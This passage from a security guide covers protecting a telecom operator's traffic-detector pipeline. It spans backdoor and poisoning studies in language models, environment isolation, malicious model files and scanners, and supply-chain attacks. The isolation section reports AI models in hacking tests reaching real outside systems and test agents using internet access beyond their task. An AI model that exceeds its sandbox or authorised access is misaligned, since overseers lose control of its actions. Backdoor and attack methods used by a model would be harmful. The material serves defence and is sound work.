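The two 2026 studies also found different effects of model size. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor grew stronger as models got larger. Graf and colleagues taught models to favour one company over another. After fine-tuning on clean data, larger models kept less of this bias, with under 15% of the original effect remaining at 709 million parameters and about 40% at 65 million. The results may differ because Graf's team planted a general preference with no trigger, while Hu's team planted a fixed response to a trigger.

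All three studies used language models, whereas a traffic classifier learns from tables of numbers, so the figure of 250 does not apply to the backbone. The operator should still be wary of limits set as percentages. A rule that accepts any batch with less than 0.1% suspicious records would let almost 10,000 of them into a batch of ten million, and one customer can generate that many connections in minutes. Hu's team concludes that filters would need to catch nearly all the poisoned data, and no outlier check on backbone traffic is likely to do that.

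Another defence is to train several models on separate parts of the data and investigate when they disagree. Both the NSA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre suggest this, though the Australian centre warns that the cost may be too high for low-risk systems. If the operator trained one model per region, an attacker who poisoned one region's data would affect only that model, but an attacker with devices in every region could affect them all. An attacker can also spread poisoned data over many rounds of retraining so that no single batch looks suspicious.

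### Hiding personal data

After the security review, the team removes data the model doesn't need, such as customer names and account numbers. Network addresses are harder to remove, because the model may have to recognise that one device contacted 5,000 others in a minute.

The simplest solution is to replace each address with a pseudonym, a code that stays the same throughout the dataset. The team should compute it with a secret key. There are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, so if the codes came from an ordinary hash function, a thief could compute the code for every possible address and look up the matches. Pseudonyms reduce accuracy only a little if the model just needs to tell devices apart, but more if it needs to know which addresses belong to the same network. They stop a casual reader from recognising a customer, but someone who already knows that the customer contacts a certain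 clinic every Tuesday and a certain school every morning can still recognise them by that pattern.

Masking replaces real values with invented ones that keep the same overall distribution. The NSA recommends it where possible because it reduces the harm from a leak. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, attackers may still extract training data from the model, but masking and other forms of obfuscation make that data less sensitive.

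Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about one person, and it achieves this with random noise. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one includes a certain customer's records and the other leaves them out. A randomised procedure M, such as a training program, is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

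Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Epsilon (ε) is the privacy budget, and a smaller value means stronger privacy. At zero, every result is equally likely with or without any one customer's data, and the model learns nothing from the data. Suppose an attacker attempting membership inference is initially 50% sure that a customer was in the training data. After studying the model, the attacker can be at most 52.5% sure if ε is 0.1, 73% if ε is 1, and 99% if ε is 5.

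Differential privacy reduces accuracy. Suppose the operator wants to publish how many customers contacted a malware server, and the true number is 12. The standard method adds noise with a typical size (standard deviation) of about 1.4 divided by ε. With ε at 1, the published number will usually be within two or three of the truth. With ε at 0.1, the noise is typically about 14, which makes the number useless. In training, the program limits each person's effect on every adjustment of the weights and adds noise to the total, usually under a slightly weaker guarantee that allows a small extra probability, delta. An anomaly detector is likely to lose more accuracy than most models because it has to learn from rare events, and differential privacy limits the influence of anything that appears in only a few records.

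The operator also has to apply the guarantee to whole customers rather than single flow records, which requires more noise. If it covers single records with ε at 0.01, a customer with 1,000 records has a combined budget of 10. That customer's data can then make a given result up to e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely, which is hardly any protection. The guarantee gives some protection against poisoning too, because with ε at 0.01 per record, 250 planted records can make a given result at most e^2.5, or about 12, times as likely.

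Federated learning leaves the raw records where they are. A central server sends the current model to each region, which trains it on local records and returns the updated weights. The server then combines these into a new shared model, usually by averaging them in proportion to each region's share of the records. Ericsson suggests considering the method when training data is spread over several places.

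The central team never sees the raw records, which protects them but also prevents the team from inspecting them for poison. An intruder in the region with the 20% share can multiply the change it sends by five to cancel out the averaging and move the shared model by the full amount the intruder wants. The server can limit the size of each change, but this may slow learning from honest regions. The returned weights can also reveal something about the local records. The NSA recommends secure multi-party computation, a set of techniques that can let the server compute the combined result without seeing each region's contribution, though this makes it harder to tell which region sent a bad one. Accuracy may also fall if a business district and a holiday resort have such different traffic that the average suits neither.

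For a single operator that already holds all the records, federated learning probably brings more trouble than benefit. It makes more sense between companies, or between countries whose laws restrict the transfer of data. Keyed pseudonyms are a reasonable minimum for the backbone dataset, and differential privacy is worth its drawbacks mainly for models or statistics that leave the company.

### Storing and deleting the dataset

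The team now freezes the approved records as a numbered snapshot. It computes a digest of the snapshot, and the person who approved it adds a digital signature, a value made with a private key that anyone with the matching public key can check. Under the NSA's guidance, every training run begins with a check of the stored data's certificate, and if the check fails, the run stops and an audit begins. Later corrections go in as new entries, each signed by whoever made it. These steps prevent unnoticed changes after approval, but the snapshot still contains any poisoned data that the reviewers missed.

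Encryption protects the snapshot if someone steals a disk or taps a connection, and the NSA recommends AES-256 for stored data. It doesn't stop a thief with a valid account, because the system decrypts the data for whoever uses that account. The operator therefore also needs access limits and a log of who read or changed what. The NSA advises keeping the history of changes in a signed ledger that accepts only additions, so that no single person can rewrite it. It also advises giving a system's outputs the same classification as its inputs, so alarms that name customers deserve the same care as the flow records.

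Deleting flow records early protects privacy, but investigators may discover poisoned data months after training and want to see the original batch. Keeping each batch's source, time, digest and review notes for longer than the records partly solves this problem. This metadata can show that a suspect batch went into the model, but not what the batch contained.

When the retention period ends, the operator has to delete the data and its backups. The NSA lists overwriting, block erasure and cryptographic erasure as ways to wipe drives before they are reused or retired. Cryptographic erasure destroys the key so that the encrypted data becomes unreadable. Wiping the drives does not remove what a model has learned from the records. An operator that has to erase one customer's data completely may therefore need to retrain every model that used it, which requires knowing which models those are.

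## Isolated environments for research and training

Once a data scientist opens the approved snapshot of flow records, the snapshot's safety depends on the computer used to analyze it. Data scientists usually work in notebooks, which are documents that combine text and charts with code the user can run piece by piece. A notebook runs whatever code its user types, including a command that copies the whole dataset somewhere else. The operator can't restrict a notebook to a list of approved programs, as it might a billing server, because experiments require trying new code.

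Research also needs real data, because synthetic traffic would lack the irregularities that a detector has to learn to tolerate, such as those caused by faulty router cards and quarterly bank transfers. As a result, ten million real records share an environment with unreviewed code. Training jobs increase the risk because they run unattended for hours and need to read data, fetch code and store results. Teams often give them accounts with broad rights so that nothing fails overnight.

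The IBM research on stolen credentials came from X-Force Red, a team that attacks companies at their request. In *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, Hawkins and Thompson needed only the ordinary interfaces of Azure Machine Learning, BigML and Google's Vertex AI to carry out their thefts and poisoning. They also found a lack of public rules for detecting such misuse.

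Hawkins, in *Becoming the trainer*, examined the connections between components. Some notebooks contained plain-text passwords for other systems, and training machines often kept credentials where an intruder could read them. A change to shared code could reach a training machine without anyone's approval, because automation fetched and ran the latest version. On Amazon's SageMaker, an attacker with read-only access to the platform could steal a model, and one who could also write to the underlying storage could replace a model. Hawkins's team used these methods in client exercises, so they work outside a laboratory, but neither study reports how often they succeed.

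### ShadowRay

The X-Force studies assume that the attacker has a login, but the ShadowRay attackers did not need one. Ray is an open-source framework that spreads computing jobs over a group of machines, called a cluster. Anyone who could reach a cluster's control panel over the network could run jobs on the cluster. Anyscale, which maintains Ray, regards this as a design feature because the documentation tells users to run Ray only in a closed network, but many users put it on the open internet.

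Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* reports that intruders had been inside some machines for at least seven months. The machines held database passwords, keys to cloud accounts and tokens that could overwrite a company's published models, though the intruders' most visible activity was mining cryptocurrency. Because Anyscale disputed that the weakness they exploited was a flaw, many security scanners ignored it, and a team could scan a vulnerable cluster and get a clean result. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, dates the campaign from September 2023 to March 2024.

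*Towards Secure MLOps* reports that the attackers removed "more than $1 billion worth of data", but Oligo's own report gives no value for stolen data. It estimates that the machines and computing power that might have been compromised were worth almost a billion dollars, based partly on cloud rental prices, which reached $858,480 a year for one machine. At that price, renting about 1,165 machines for a year would cost a billion dollars. Oligo sells protection against such attacks, so it had some interest in a large estimate.

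*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a new campaign that different attackers carried out after the first was publicized. It may have begun in September 2024 and was still active in November 2025. The intruders used Ray's own scheduling functions to spread to every machine in a cluster, and limited their processor use to about 60% so that owners would be slower to notice. More than 230,000 Ray servers were by then reachable from the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first report. Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed only a portion of these as vulnerable or compromised, and some were decoys that researchers had set up.

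If the telecom operator trains its detector on a Ray cluster, a firewall and a login page in front of the control panel would block this attack. Both are cheap and can be added without a fix from Anyscale.

### Building the environment in layers

The operator starts with separate accounts and networks for research, automated training and live service (production). This follows ETSI's rule that non-public training data stay in the training and development environments. An engineer investigating a false alarm therefore can't copy last month's dataset onto the live system. Continuous retraining also has to run on separate machines from those serving the model. The live system still handles flow records as they arrive, because on a natural reading of the rule, these become training data only when they are added to a dataset.

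The direction of each connection also matters. The quarantine machine sends each approved batch into the research network, and no machine in research can open a connection back. Neither research nor training has a route to the network that manages the routers, so an intruder who takes over a notebook can read the records in it but can't reconfigure the routers.

Within each environment, every person and job has its own account with only the rights it needs. A data scientist can read the pseudonymised snapshot, but the secret key that produced the pseudonyms stays in an account that no researcher can open. A training job can read one snapshot and write to one folder of candidate models. Since Hawkins replaced a model through the storage underneath the platform, the team has to review an account's rights on the platform, the storage and the code repository together. Reviewers who checked each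 system separately could approve rights that are dangerous in combination.

Short-lived credentials replace the passwords that people leave in notebooks. When a job starts, the platform issues it a token that expires after, say, an hour, and renews the token for as long as the job runs. If someone finds the token in an old notebook a month later, it will no longer work. Short-lived credentials protect much less against an intruder inside a running notebook, because the intruder can use the current token and probably obtain the next one.

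Researchers constantly need new software libraries. They can install these from an internal mirror, a copy of the public collection that contains only versions the operator has approved. The mirror keeps out some malicious packages and removes the most common reason for giving a notebook an internet connection.

The firewall can then refuse outbound traffic by default. At 100 bytes per record, the ten million flow records take up one gigabyte, which a connection of 100 megabits per second could transfer out in 80 seconds. No analyst can respond to an alert that fast, so monitoring alone is not enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the same default among the changes the company made to its computing clusters.

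Broad exceptions to the default are risky. The ShadowRay 2.0 attackers distributed their software through GitLab and then GitHub, two code-sharing sites that many companies allow through their firewalls. A rule that allows access to an entire site of this kind also allows access to an intruder's page on it, and lets a thief upload data there. A safer exception allows only downloads from a single repository. The operator should also filter domain-name lookups, because a program can hide data in the names it looks up.

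Some files, such as presentation charts or a candidate model, have to leave the research environment. The researcher puts them in an export folder, a second person approves them, and the system records each file's size, digest and approver. A traffic classifier may take up only a few megabytes, so a limit of 50 megabytes per file would let it through but block the one-gigabyte dataset. Someone could still export the dataset in twenty pieces, so the operator also needs a weekly limit on each person's total. The reviewer can't tell by looking at a model's weights whether they reveal anything about the training records.

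Work moves in one direction, from research to production. A researcher submits code, and an engineer reviews it before any automation fetches it. The training pipeline then rebuilds the model from the reviewed code and the approved snapshot. Production fetches the model from a handover store and checks its signature, and no research account can write to the live system. An intruder who gains access to a notebook therefore can't replace the detector directly. But a subtle change to the code will get through if the reviewing engineer doesn't recognise it.

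### Confidential computing

These layers protect the data from outsiders and from the operator's own staff. But if the operator rents its machines, the cloud provider's administrators still control the hardware. Encrypting the stored snapshot doesn't stop them from reading the records, because an ordinary processor keeps the records unencrypted in memory while it works on them. In confidential computing, the processor encrypts the memory of a virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares hardware with others) with a key that never leaves the chip. The provider's software can start and stop the virtual machine but can't read its contents.

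The operator also needs evidence that it is dealing with such a machine, which remote attestation provides. As the virtual machine starts, the chip computes digests of the firmware and software that it loads. The operator's key server sends a random number, and the chip returns a report containing the digests and the number, signed with a private key that the manufacturer has certified. The server checks the signature, confirms that the number is the one it sent, which rules out an old report, and compares the digests with the values it expects. It releases the key that decrypts the flow records only if all three checks pass. If the provider has loaded altered software, the digests differ and the data stays encrypted.

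The slowdown from confidential computing depends mostly on how much data moves between chips. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical queries to language models, mainly from transfers between the processor and the accelerator, the chip that does most of the calculation. Training on several accelerators can be far slower because they exchange results at every step. In tests by Jonghyun Lee and colleagues (2025) with four accelerators in confidential mode, a training step took 8 times as long on average and up to 41.6 times as long for one model. Nvidia's later Blackwell chips can encrypt the direct links between accelerators, which the company says causes almost no slowdown. The operator's traffic classifier is probably small enough to train on one accelerator, which would avoid most of the slowdown.

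Attacks have broken this protection several times. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on recent Intel and AMD server processors. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they recorded the encrypted traffic between a processor and its memory and recovered attestation keys from it. An attacker with such a key can sign a false report, and the operator's server would then release the flow records to an unprotected machine. The researchers found that the stolen keys could also undermine attestation for Nvidia's accelerators.

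TEE.fail requires physical access to the server, and Intel and AMD do not promise that their confidential computing products will stop physical attacks. This is a problem for a customer whose main worry is the cloud provider, which has physical access to all the hardware. Confidential computing is better suited to stopping an administrator who is snooping remotely, or another customer who has broken out of a neighbouring virtual machine. A malicious package inside the protected machine can still read the records, just as the training program does.

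### How much protection is enough

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report for the American research organisation RAND, offers a scale of five security levels for such decisions. Each is defined by the strongest attackers that a system at that level can probably stop from stealing a model's weights.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
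| 2 | Professional hackers who look for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-level hacking organisations |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

The RAND report covers 38 attack methods and estimates which attackers could carry out each one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. RAND's team wrote the scale of security levels for companies at the frontier of AI. Level 5 is still a goal even for those companies, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes an effort to define a standard for reaching it without giving up productivity. Some of the requirements, such as new buildings and special hardware, take years of planning.

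Level 3 seems a sensible target for the traffic model, because the operator's likely opponents include criminal gangs and its own insiders. The layers above provide part of that protection. State spies break into telecom networks too, but they would probably want the flow records more than the weights, so the operator may decide to protect its data store better than its models. The scale measures only resistance to theft, so a pipeline that keeps its weights safe from a foreign intelligence service could still train them on poisoned traffic.

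Some information worth stealing is not in the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the framework to techniques and design knowledge, and has its own list of 44 ways of attacking and five cumulative levels. Such knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. The operator's equivalent secret is which features of the traffic the detector relies on. An attacker who knows them can plan an evasion without a copy of the model, and the leak won't show up in any export folder.

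### Isolation has to be tested

In 2026, several organisations with strong security teams found that environments they had believed closed were open. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents, involving seven test runs, in which its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The models were doing hacking exercises and had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic also faults the models' behaviour, but believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

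The incidents went unnoticed for months. The earliest dates from January 2026, and Anthropic began looking only in July, after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither the company nor its testing partner had known about the misconfiguration, and carefully checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped. The partner was Irregular, which helped write RAND's security levels. According to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026), Irregular's chief executive said in November that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that the firm corrected this the same day.

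Finding the failures afterwards took far more work than correcting them. Testing the connection before each run would have taken seconds, but Anthropic ended up searching about 141,000 records of test runs and missing one of the four incidents. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million records, of which 9.2 million needed a closer look.

A workload without direct internet access isn't necessarily isolated. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes workloads that had no direct internet access but could reach shared services that did. The operator's package mirror is one such service, since it fetches libraries from outside for every notebook. OpenAI now puts two independent layers of network control around its riskier workloads, prevents workloads from changing their own network boundaries, and is building tools to test the isolation regularly.

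The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its test agents internet access, and some of them used it for things outside their task. Even approved access therefore needs limits on its use, and AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists tighter internet controls and live monitoring among the remedies.

A malicious package in the same notebook as the traffic classifier can search for an open connection, and so can an AI coding assistant that a data scientist runs there, even though the classifier itself can't. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer, the environment's configuration, and now asks its testing partners to verify that configuration before every evaluation. The operator can do the same with a short script that runs inside the research environment before each training job and after every network change.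 The script tries to contact a public website, the routers' management network and the production store. If any attempt succeeds, the job doesn't start.

The script that tests isolation by trying to reach the internet also needs testing, because a broken script would fail to connect and wrongly report that the environment is isolated. The team can occasionally run it on a machine with internet access, where it should raise an alert. The script should also try indirect routes, such as requesting an unapproved address through the package mirror.

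### What isolation costs researchers

Strict isolation slows people down. A data scientist who could once install a library in a minute may have to wait two days for approval, even if the library turns out to be the wrong one. Error messages are harder to look up, and colleagues at a university can't simply log in. None of the sources on isolation measures the lost time. The best available figures come from Anthropic, which moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work for part of 2026 and paused most new product features, though that effort covered much more than research environments. After the test incidents, Anthropic and AISI also suspended some of their evaluations, and AISI couldn't resume most of its work until around the end of September.

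People who find the rules too slow will work around them. A researcher might copy the flow records to a laptop, borrow a colleague's account with wider access, or train the model in a private cloud account that the security team doesn't know about. The operator then loses both the protection and the logs, and is worse off than with a looser environment that people use. Ray's users had a clear written warning to keep it off the open internet, but the number of exposed servers still grew enormously.

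So the secure environment has to be convenient enough to compete with less secure alternatives. The operator can approve the few hundred most popular libraries in advance and promise a decision on any other within a working day. It can also supply an invented dataset in the same format as the flow records, so researchers can get their code running on their laptops before using the real data. OpenAI's new rules include a similar compromise. A service gives workloads stored copies of web pages, and live access is granted only case by case.

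Some exceptions will be unavoidable, and temporary ones often become permanent because nobody remembers to remove them. Each should have an owner and an expiry date, after which the firewall closes the connection automatically. If the same request recurs, the operator should change the environment to meet it. A small team with one classifier may be unable to maintain every layer. The ones to keep would be separate accounts, blocked outbound traffic and a regular test of both, since they limit the damage even when an attacker already has a researcher's password.

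## Models and software taken from outside

Even with outbound traffic blocked, the operator's research network depends on other people's work, which arrives through the package mirror and the quarantine machine. A typical pipeline imports:

- pretrained weights, which developers adapt with a smaller amount of their own data
- datasets, such as the public collection of labelled floods
- libraries for handling data and training models, most of which bring in further libraries
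- container images, which are ready-made bundles of an operating system and software in which the pipeline's jobs run
- build tools, including the programs that test, scan and package code

In August 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, a white paper that maps common attacks to nine stages of the machine-learning lifecycle. The paper places attacks through outside components at every stage except monitoring.

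A compromised import can do damage without changing the model. Suppose the operator uses an open-source library to turn flow records into the numbers the detector takes as input. An attacker steals the maintainer's password and publishes a new version that skips every record from a certain block of addresses. The operator's build system automatically installs the latest version and packages it with the detector. The release tests pass because no test record comes from those addresses. In live service, the model never receives the attacker's traffic, although its weights are the ones the data scientists approved.

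### Model files that run code

Some model files are closer to programs than to data. Python's pickle format, which PyTorch and other libraries use to save models, stores an object as a series of instructions for rebuilding it. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *DITTO* that the loading program carries out these instructions one at a time and keeps the intermediate results on a stack. Some instructions put a number or text on the stack, while others look up a Python function by name or call it with values from the stack.

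A legitimate file needs these abilities, for example to call the function that creates an array of the right shape. A malicious file can use them to call the function that runs operating-system commands and pass it the attacker's command. That command can run while the file is still loading, before the model receives any input.

Weight-only formats such as safetensors remove this risk by using a fixed layout that stores the name, number type and shape of each array of weights, followed by the numbers themselves. The file can't call a function. To run code, an attacker would have to find a bug in the program that reads the file, which is much harder than using a format that allows function calls by design.

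Safetensors does not store the code that arranges the weights into a working model, so the user has to get that code elsewhere. If it comes from the same repository as the weights, an attacker can put the malware in that code instead.

Converting a pickle file to safetensors does not change what the weights do. It copies every number, including any that form a backdoor. OpenSSF warns that backdoors in pretrained weights can persist through later retraining, as Hu's team found in language models.

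Pickle is still common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Each was less than a year old at the end of June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 of the repositories (9.3%), including files from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM.

Users who need to open a pickle file can use a restricted loader, which blocks any function outside an approved list. PyTorch includes one. But harmless models sometimes need functions that aren't on the list, and these models fail to load. PickleBall, a research loader that builds a separate list for each library, failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models in its developers' evaluation.

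### Three cases from 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source Python library that gives programs a single interface to many companies' language models. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the public index from which most Python users install libraries. The code collected passwords, cloud keys and other credentials and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Installing the second version was enough to trigger the code (Willison, 2026, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*).

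The attackers probably got in through Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran as part of their automated build. The same attackers or others had already compromised Trivy. An advisory circulated by Openwall (2026) attributes the malicious releases to an access token exposed through the compromised scanner. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives the same explanation, but as a belief rather than a finding.

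The discovery owed a lot to luck. FutureSearch (2026) found the malware after a code editor plugin installed LiteLLM as a dependency. According to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*, a mistake in the malware made it start copies of itself until the machine crashed. Without that mistake, it might have gone undetected for much longer. FutureSearch also noticed that LiteLLM's public code repository had no release matching the new version, a mismatch that an automated check could have caught.

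Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, while Integrity360 reports that PyPI blocked downloads at 13:38 UTC, about three hours after the first upload. LiteLLM's advice covers anyone who installed the library during a window of more than five hours. VPNCentral's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials* cites the security firm Endor Labs' figure of more than 95 million downloads a month. At that rate, users would download the library about 90,000 times in 40 minutes and about 400,000 times in three hours. The number of victims must be lower, since many of those downloads would have been of older versions.

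In the second case, on 7 May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer identified malware in a Hugging Face repository that posed as OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied its description almost word for word. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the malware was in a loading script, which users ran if they followed the repository's instructions. A function in the script, whose name suggested that it checked the files' integrity, fetched a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows machines. Because the script got its commands from a public text-sharing site, the attacker could change the attack without editing the repository.

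The fake repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two machine-generated patterns. The number of people it reached is therefore unknown, and popularity on a public hub is poor evidence that a model is safe.

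In the third case the malware was in the model file itself. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes a Hugging Face model, uploaded on 27 March 2026, that opened a connection to the attacker's server and gave the attacker a command line on the victim's machine. It had 108 downloads in three days, and none of the platform's scanners flagged it. The repository supposedly held a language model that needs about 300 megabytes of weights, but the file was 10.2 kilobytes.

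Ali and Case scanned about 329,000 Hugging Face models between late March and 19 August using ModelShield, their own tool, which loads and runs each model in an isolated process and records its requests to the operating system. They found 146 malicious models but describe only four as real-world malware, or roughly one in every 82,000 scanned. That rate is a minimum, because ModelShield can't detect malicious code that doesn't run during the test.

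### How well scanners work

Most scanners read the instructions in a pickle file without running the model, and compare the functions the file uses with a list of dangerous or permitted ones. This is fast, but a function that is harmless in one file can be harmful in another. For example, many image-recognition models use a function that looks up a Python object's attributes, which an attacker could also use.

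The table combines two tests. Ali and Case ran four scanners on the first 41 malicious models that ModelShield found. Qin and colleagues ran three of those scanners on 92 malicious and 959 harmless files, and counted errors only for files the scanner could read.

| Scanner | Detected, of 41 malicious models | Files it could read, of 1,051 | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
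| ModelScan | 29% | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | 56% | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 80% | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| ModelAudit | 93% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, missed no malicious files in Qin's test but 44% in Ali and Case's. The results differ partly because Ali and Case count an unreadable file as a miss. Also, most of Qin's malicious files come from an older collection that researchers already knew, while Ali and Case's 41 models were new uploads, which are closer to what an operator faces.

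The percentages are rough guides because they depend heavily on the details of each test. Ali and Case found that Fickling caught only 2 of 84 malicious files in that older collection, whereas Qin's team found that it missed almost none of a largely overlapping set.

False alarms are a serious problem because an analyst who has dismissed many of them may well dismiss a real threat. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of the pickle files in Qin's survey "unsafe", but Qin's team inspected all 21 and found nothing malicious. In a sample of 10,000 models, Ali and Case's four scanners together flagged 565, of which 8 were malicious, or about 70 false alarms for each malicious model.

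Both teams offer their own tools as improvements. ModelShield raised no false alarms on 252 harmless models. Its perfect score on the 41 malicious models is not evidence of accuracy, because ModelShield was the tool that found them. In the 10,000-model sample, it caught 5 of the 8 malicious models. DITTO, from Qin's team, traces a pickle file's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, then uses a language model to judge their purpose. It caught all 92 malicious files and flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones, but it missed 24 of the malicious files when run with a different language model.

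All of these tools look for malicious code, but none checks the weights for backdoors, so a clean scan is no evidence about how the model will behave.

### Importing one traffic model

Suppose a university group publishes a traffic classifier with three million weights, pretrained on flow records from several research networks. The operator wants it because floods are rare on its own backbone. The download consists of a 12-megabyte pickle file, a script that prepares flow records, and a list of required libraries.

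The operator first approves the source. If a university group published the model, an engineer follows a link from the university's own website, since anyone can copy a name and description on a public hub. ETSI requires a security risk assessment of every external component, covering risks specific to AI. If the model is poorly documented, for example because the group doesn't name the networks that supplied its data, the operator must also add controls to offset the risk and share its written justification for choosing the model with users.

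Next, the operator pins the import by fixing the exact version of every component and recording its digest. For the model, this means using one numbered revision of the repository instead of whichever is newest. The pinned libraries must include indirect dependencies, as FutureSearch's experience shows. Pinning protected users of LiteLLM's official container image, which installed fixed versions and so never fetched the malicious releases.

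A digest should come from somewhere other than the download page, because an intruder who can replace the file can probably replace the digest too. The university may not publish one, since ETSI's standard doesn't cover purely academic research. If it doesn't, the operator can compute its own digest at the first download, which will at least reveal later changes.

Pinning also delays security fixes, and it doesn't protect against a version that was malicious from the start. If the mirror accepts new releases only after a week, the operator avoids attacks like the three above, which were all discovered within days. Urgent fixes need an exception to the wait, with a person checking what changed.

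The files then go to the quarantine machine for scanning. The model file is 12 megabytes, the right size for three million weights at four bytes each. The 10.2-kilobyte model would have failed this check. If PickleScan raises a warning, an analyst looks at how the file uses the suspicious function. The team then opens the file with a restricted loader on a disposable machine without a network connection, saves the weights as safetensors and deletes the pickle version. An engineer reads the preparation script or, if it is short, rewrites it.

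Scanners are imported software too, and the LiteLLM attack started with one. A scanner should run under an account that cannot access passwords or publish anything.

The operator now adds the model to its software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of everything in a product. An entry for a library gives its name, version, supplier and digest. The entry for the classifier should also give the revision it came from, the known datasets behind it, the digests of the original and converted files, and any models later derived from it. If the university announces a year later that one of its datasets contained poisoned records, the operator can look up every affected detector in minutes. The bill of materials won't reveal the poisoning by itself, and its value is limited because entries often list the training data as unknown.

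OpenSSF names CycloneDX and SPDX as the two most common formats for bills of materials. In August 2025 it judged that CycloneDX did not yet cover important parts of machine-learning pipelines, while the latest version of SPDX could record some information about AI. O-RAN has its own rule on bills of materials for open radio networks.

Next, the operator builds the deployment package from the pinned files on a fresh machine with no internet access and no long-lived credentials, then deletes the machine. Malware like that in the LiteLLM attack would find few secrets there and have no way to send them out. After the attack, LiteLLM's developers added isolated environments to their own build process and separated building more strictly from publishing. Isolation protects the build machine and its secrets, but a malicious library still ends up in the package and runs again in live service.

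Finally, the operator tests the classifier on a holdout set from its own backbone. ETSI requires developers and system operators to re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use, so the university's published scores aren't enough. Research networks carry unusual traffic, such as huge transfers between laboratories, and a model that learned to treat these as normal may miss data theft on a commercial backbone. The operator repeats the tests after adapting the model to its own records.

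### Tools that carry over from ordinary software

Most of these steps need no new kind of tool. OpenSSF recommends several tools that software teams already use, and the table shows how each one helps with the import.

| Tool | Use | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | Rates how well an open-source project reviews and updates its code | Does not assess weights or training data |
| Allstar | Enforces code review and access rules on the operator's own repositories | Has no effect on the publisher's repositories |
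| Dependency-Check, Dependency-Track | Find libraries with known vulnerabilities | Miss a malicious release that nobody has reported |
| Sigstore | Lets a publisher sign a model and users check the signature | Helps only if users also check who signed |
| SLSA | Sets levels of assurance for records of where and how an artefact was built | Does not show that the training data was clean |
| GUAC | Traces models back to their datasets and components | Depends on complete records |

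OpenSSF's white paper acknowledges that existing tools fall short on model weights, the provenance of training data and resistance to hostile inputs. A typical code scanner, for instance, can flag a dangerous command in a training script but may overlook an unsafe format for saving the model. The white paper doesn't measure how much the tools reduce attacks, so its recommendations rest on experience with ordinary software.

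### What would still get through

Suppose a member of the university group took a bribe and trained the classifier to ignore floods with one unusual pattern of packet sizes. The source is genuine and the digests match. The scanners find no malicious code, and converting the model to safetensors preserves the backdoor. The bill of materials lists the model correctly, the isolated build packages it unchanged, and the model scores well in the evaluation, as it would in any ordinary test. Further training on the operator's own records might weaken the backdoor, but the operator couldn't tell whether it had. Only tests designed to find backdoors might detect it, and they are far from reliable.

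The group could also be honest and still pass on a backdoor, if strangers had poisoned the traffic it collected.

The operator can avoid this risk by training its own classifier from scratch. A model with three million weights is small, so training it should take only modest computing power. The operator would still need examples of floods, and could take them from the public collection, which has risks of its own. But analysts can group those records, compare them with other sources and throw out the suspicious ones, while they have no comparable way to read the model's weights.

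## Tracking and signing model versions

A model's weights don't show which data it learned from or who approved it, so the operator has to record both when training each version. Suppose the operator retrains its traffic classifier every month and is about to release version 13.

ETSI requires an inventory of assets and their interdependencies. It also requires developers to keep an audit trail of model and dataset management throughout the lifecycle. It doesn't prescribe a format for each version's record, but the table contains a suggested one.

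| Field | Entry for version 13 | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Data snapshot | April snapshot and its digest | Finding every model that used a bad batch |
| Code commit | Exact revision of the training and preparation code | Finding models built with faulty code |
| Settings | Learning rate, random seed, alarm threshold | Repeating the training run |
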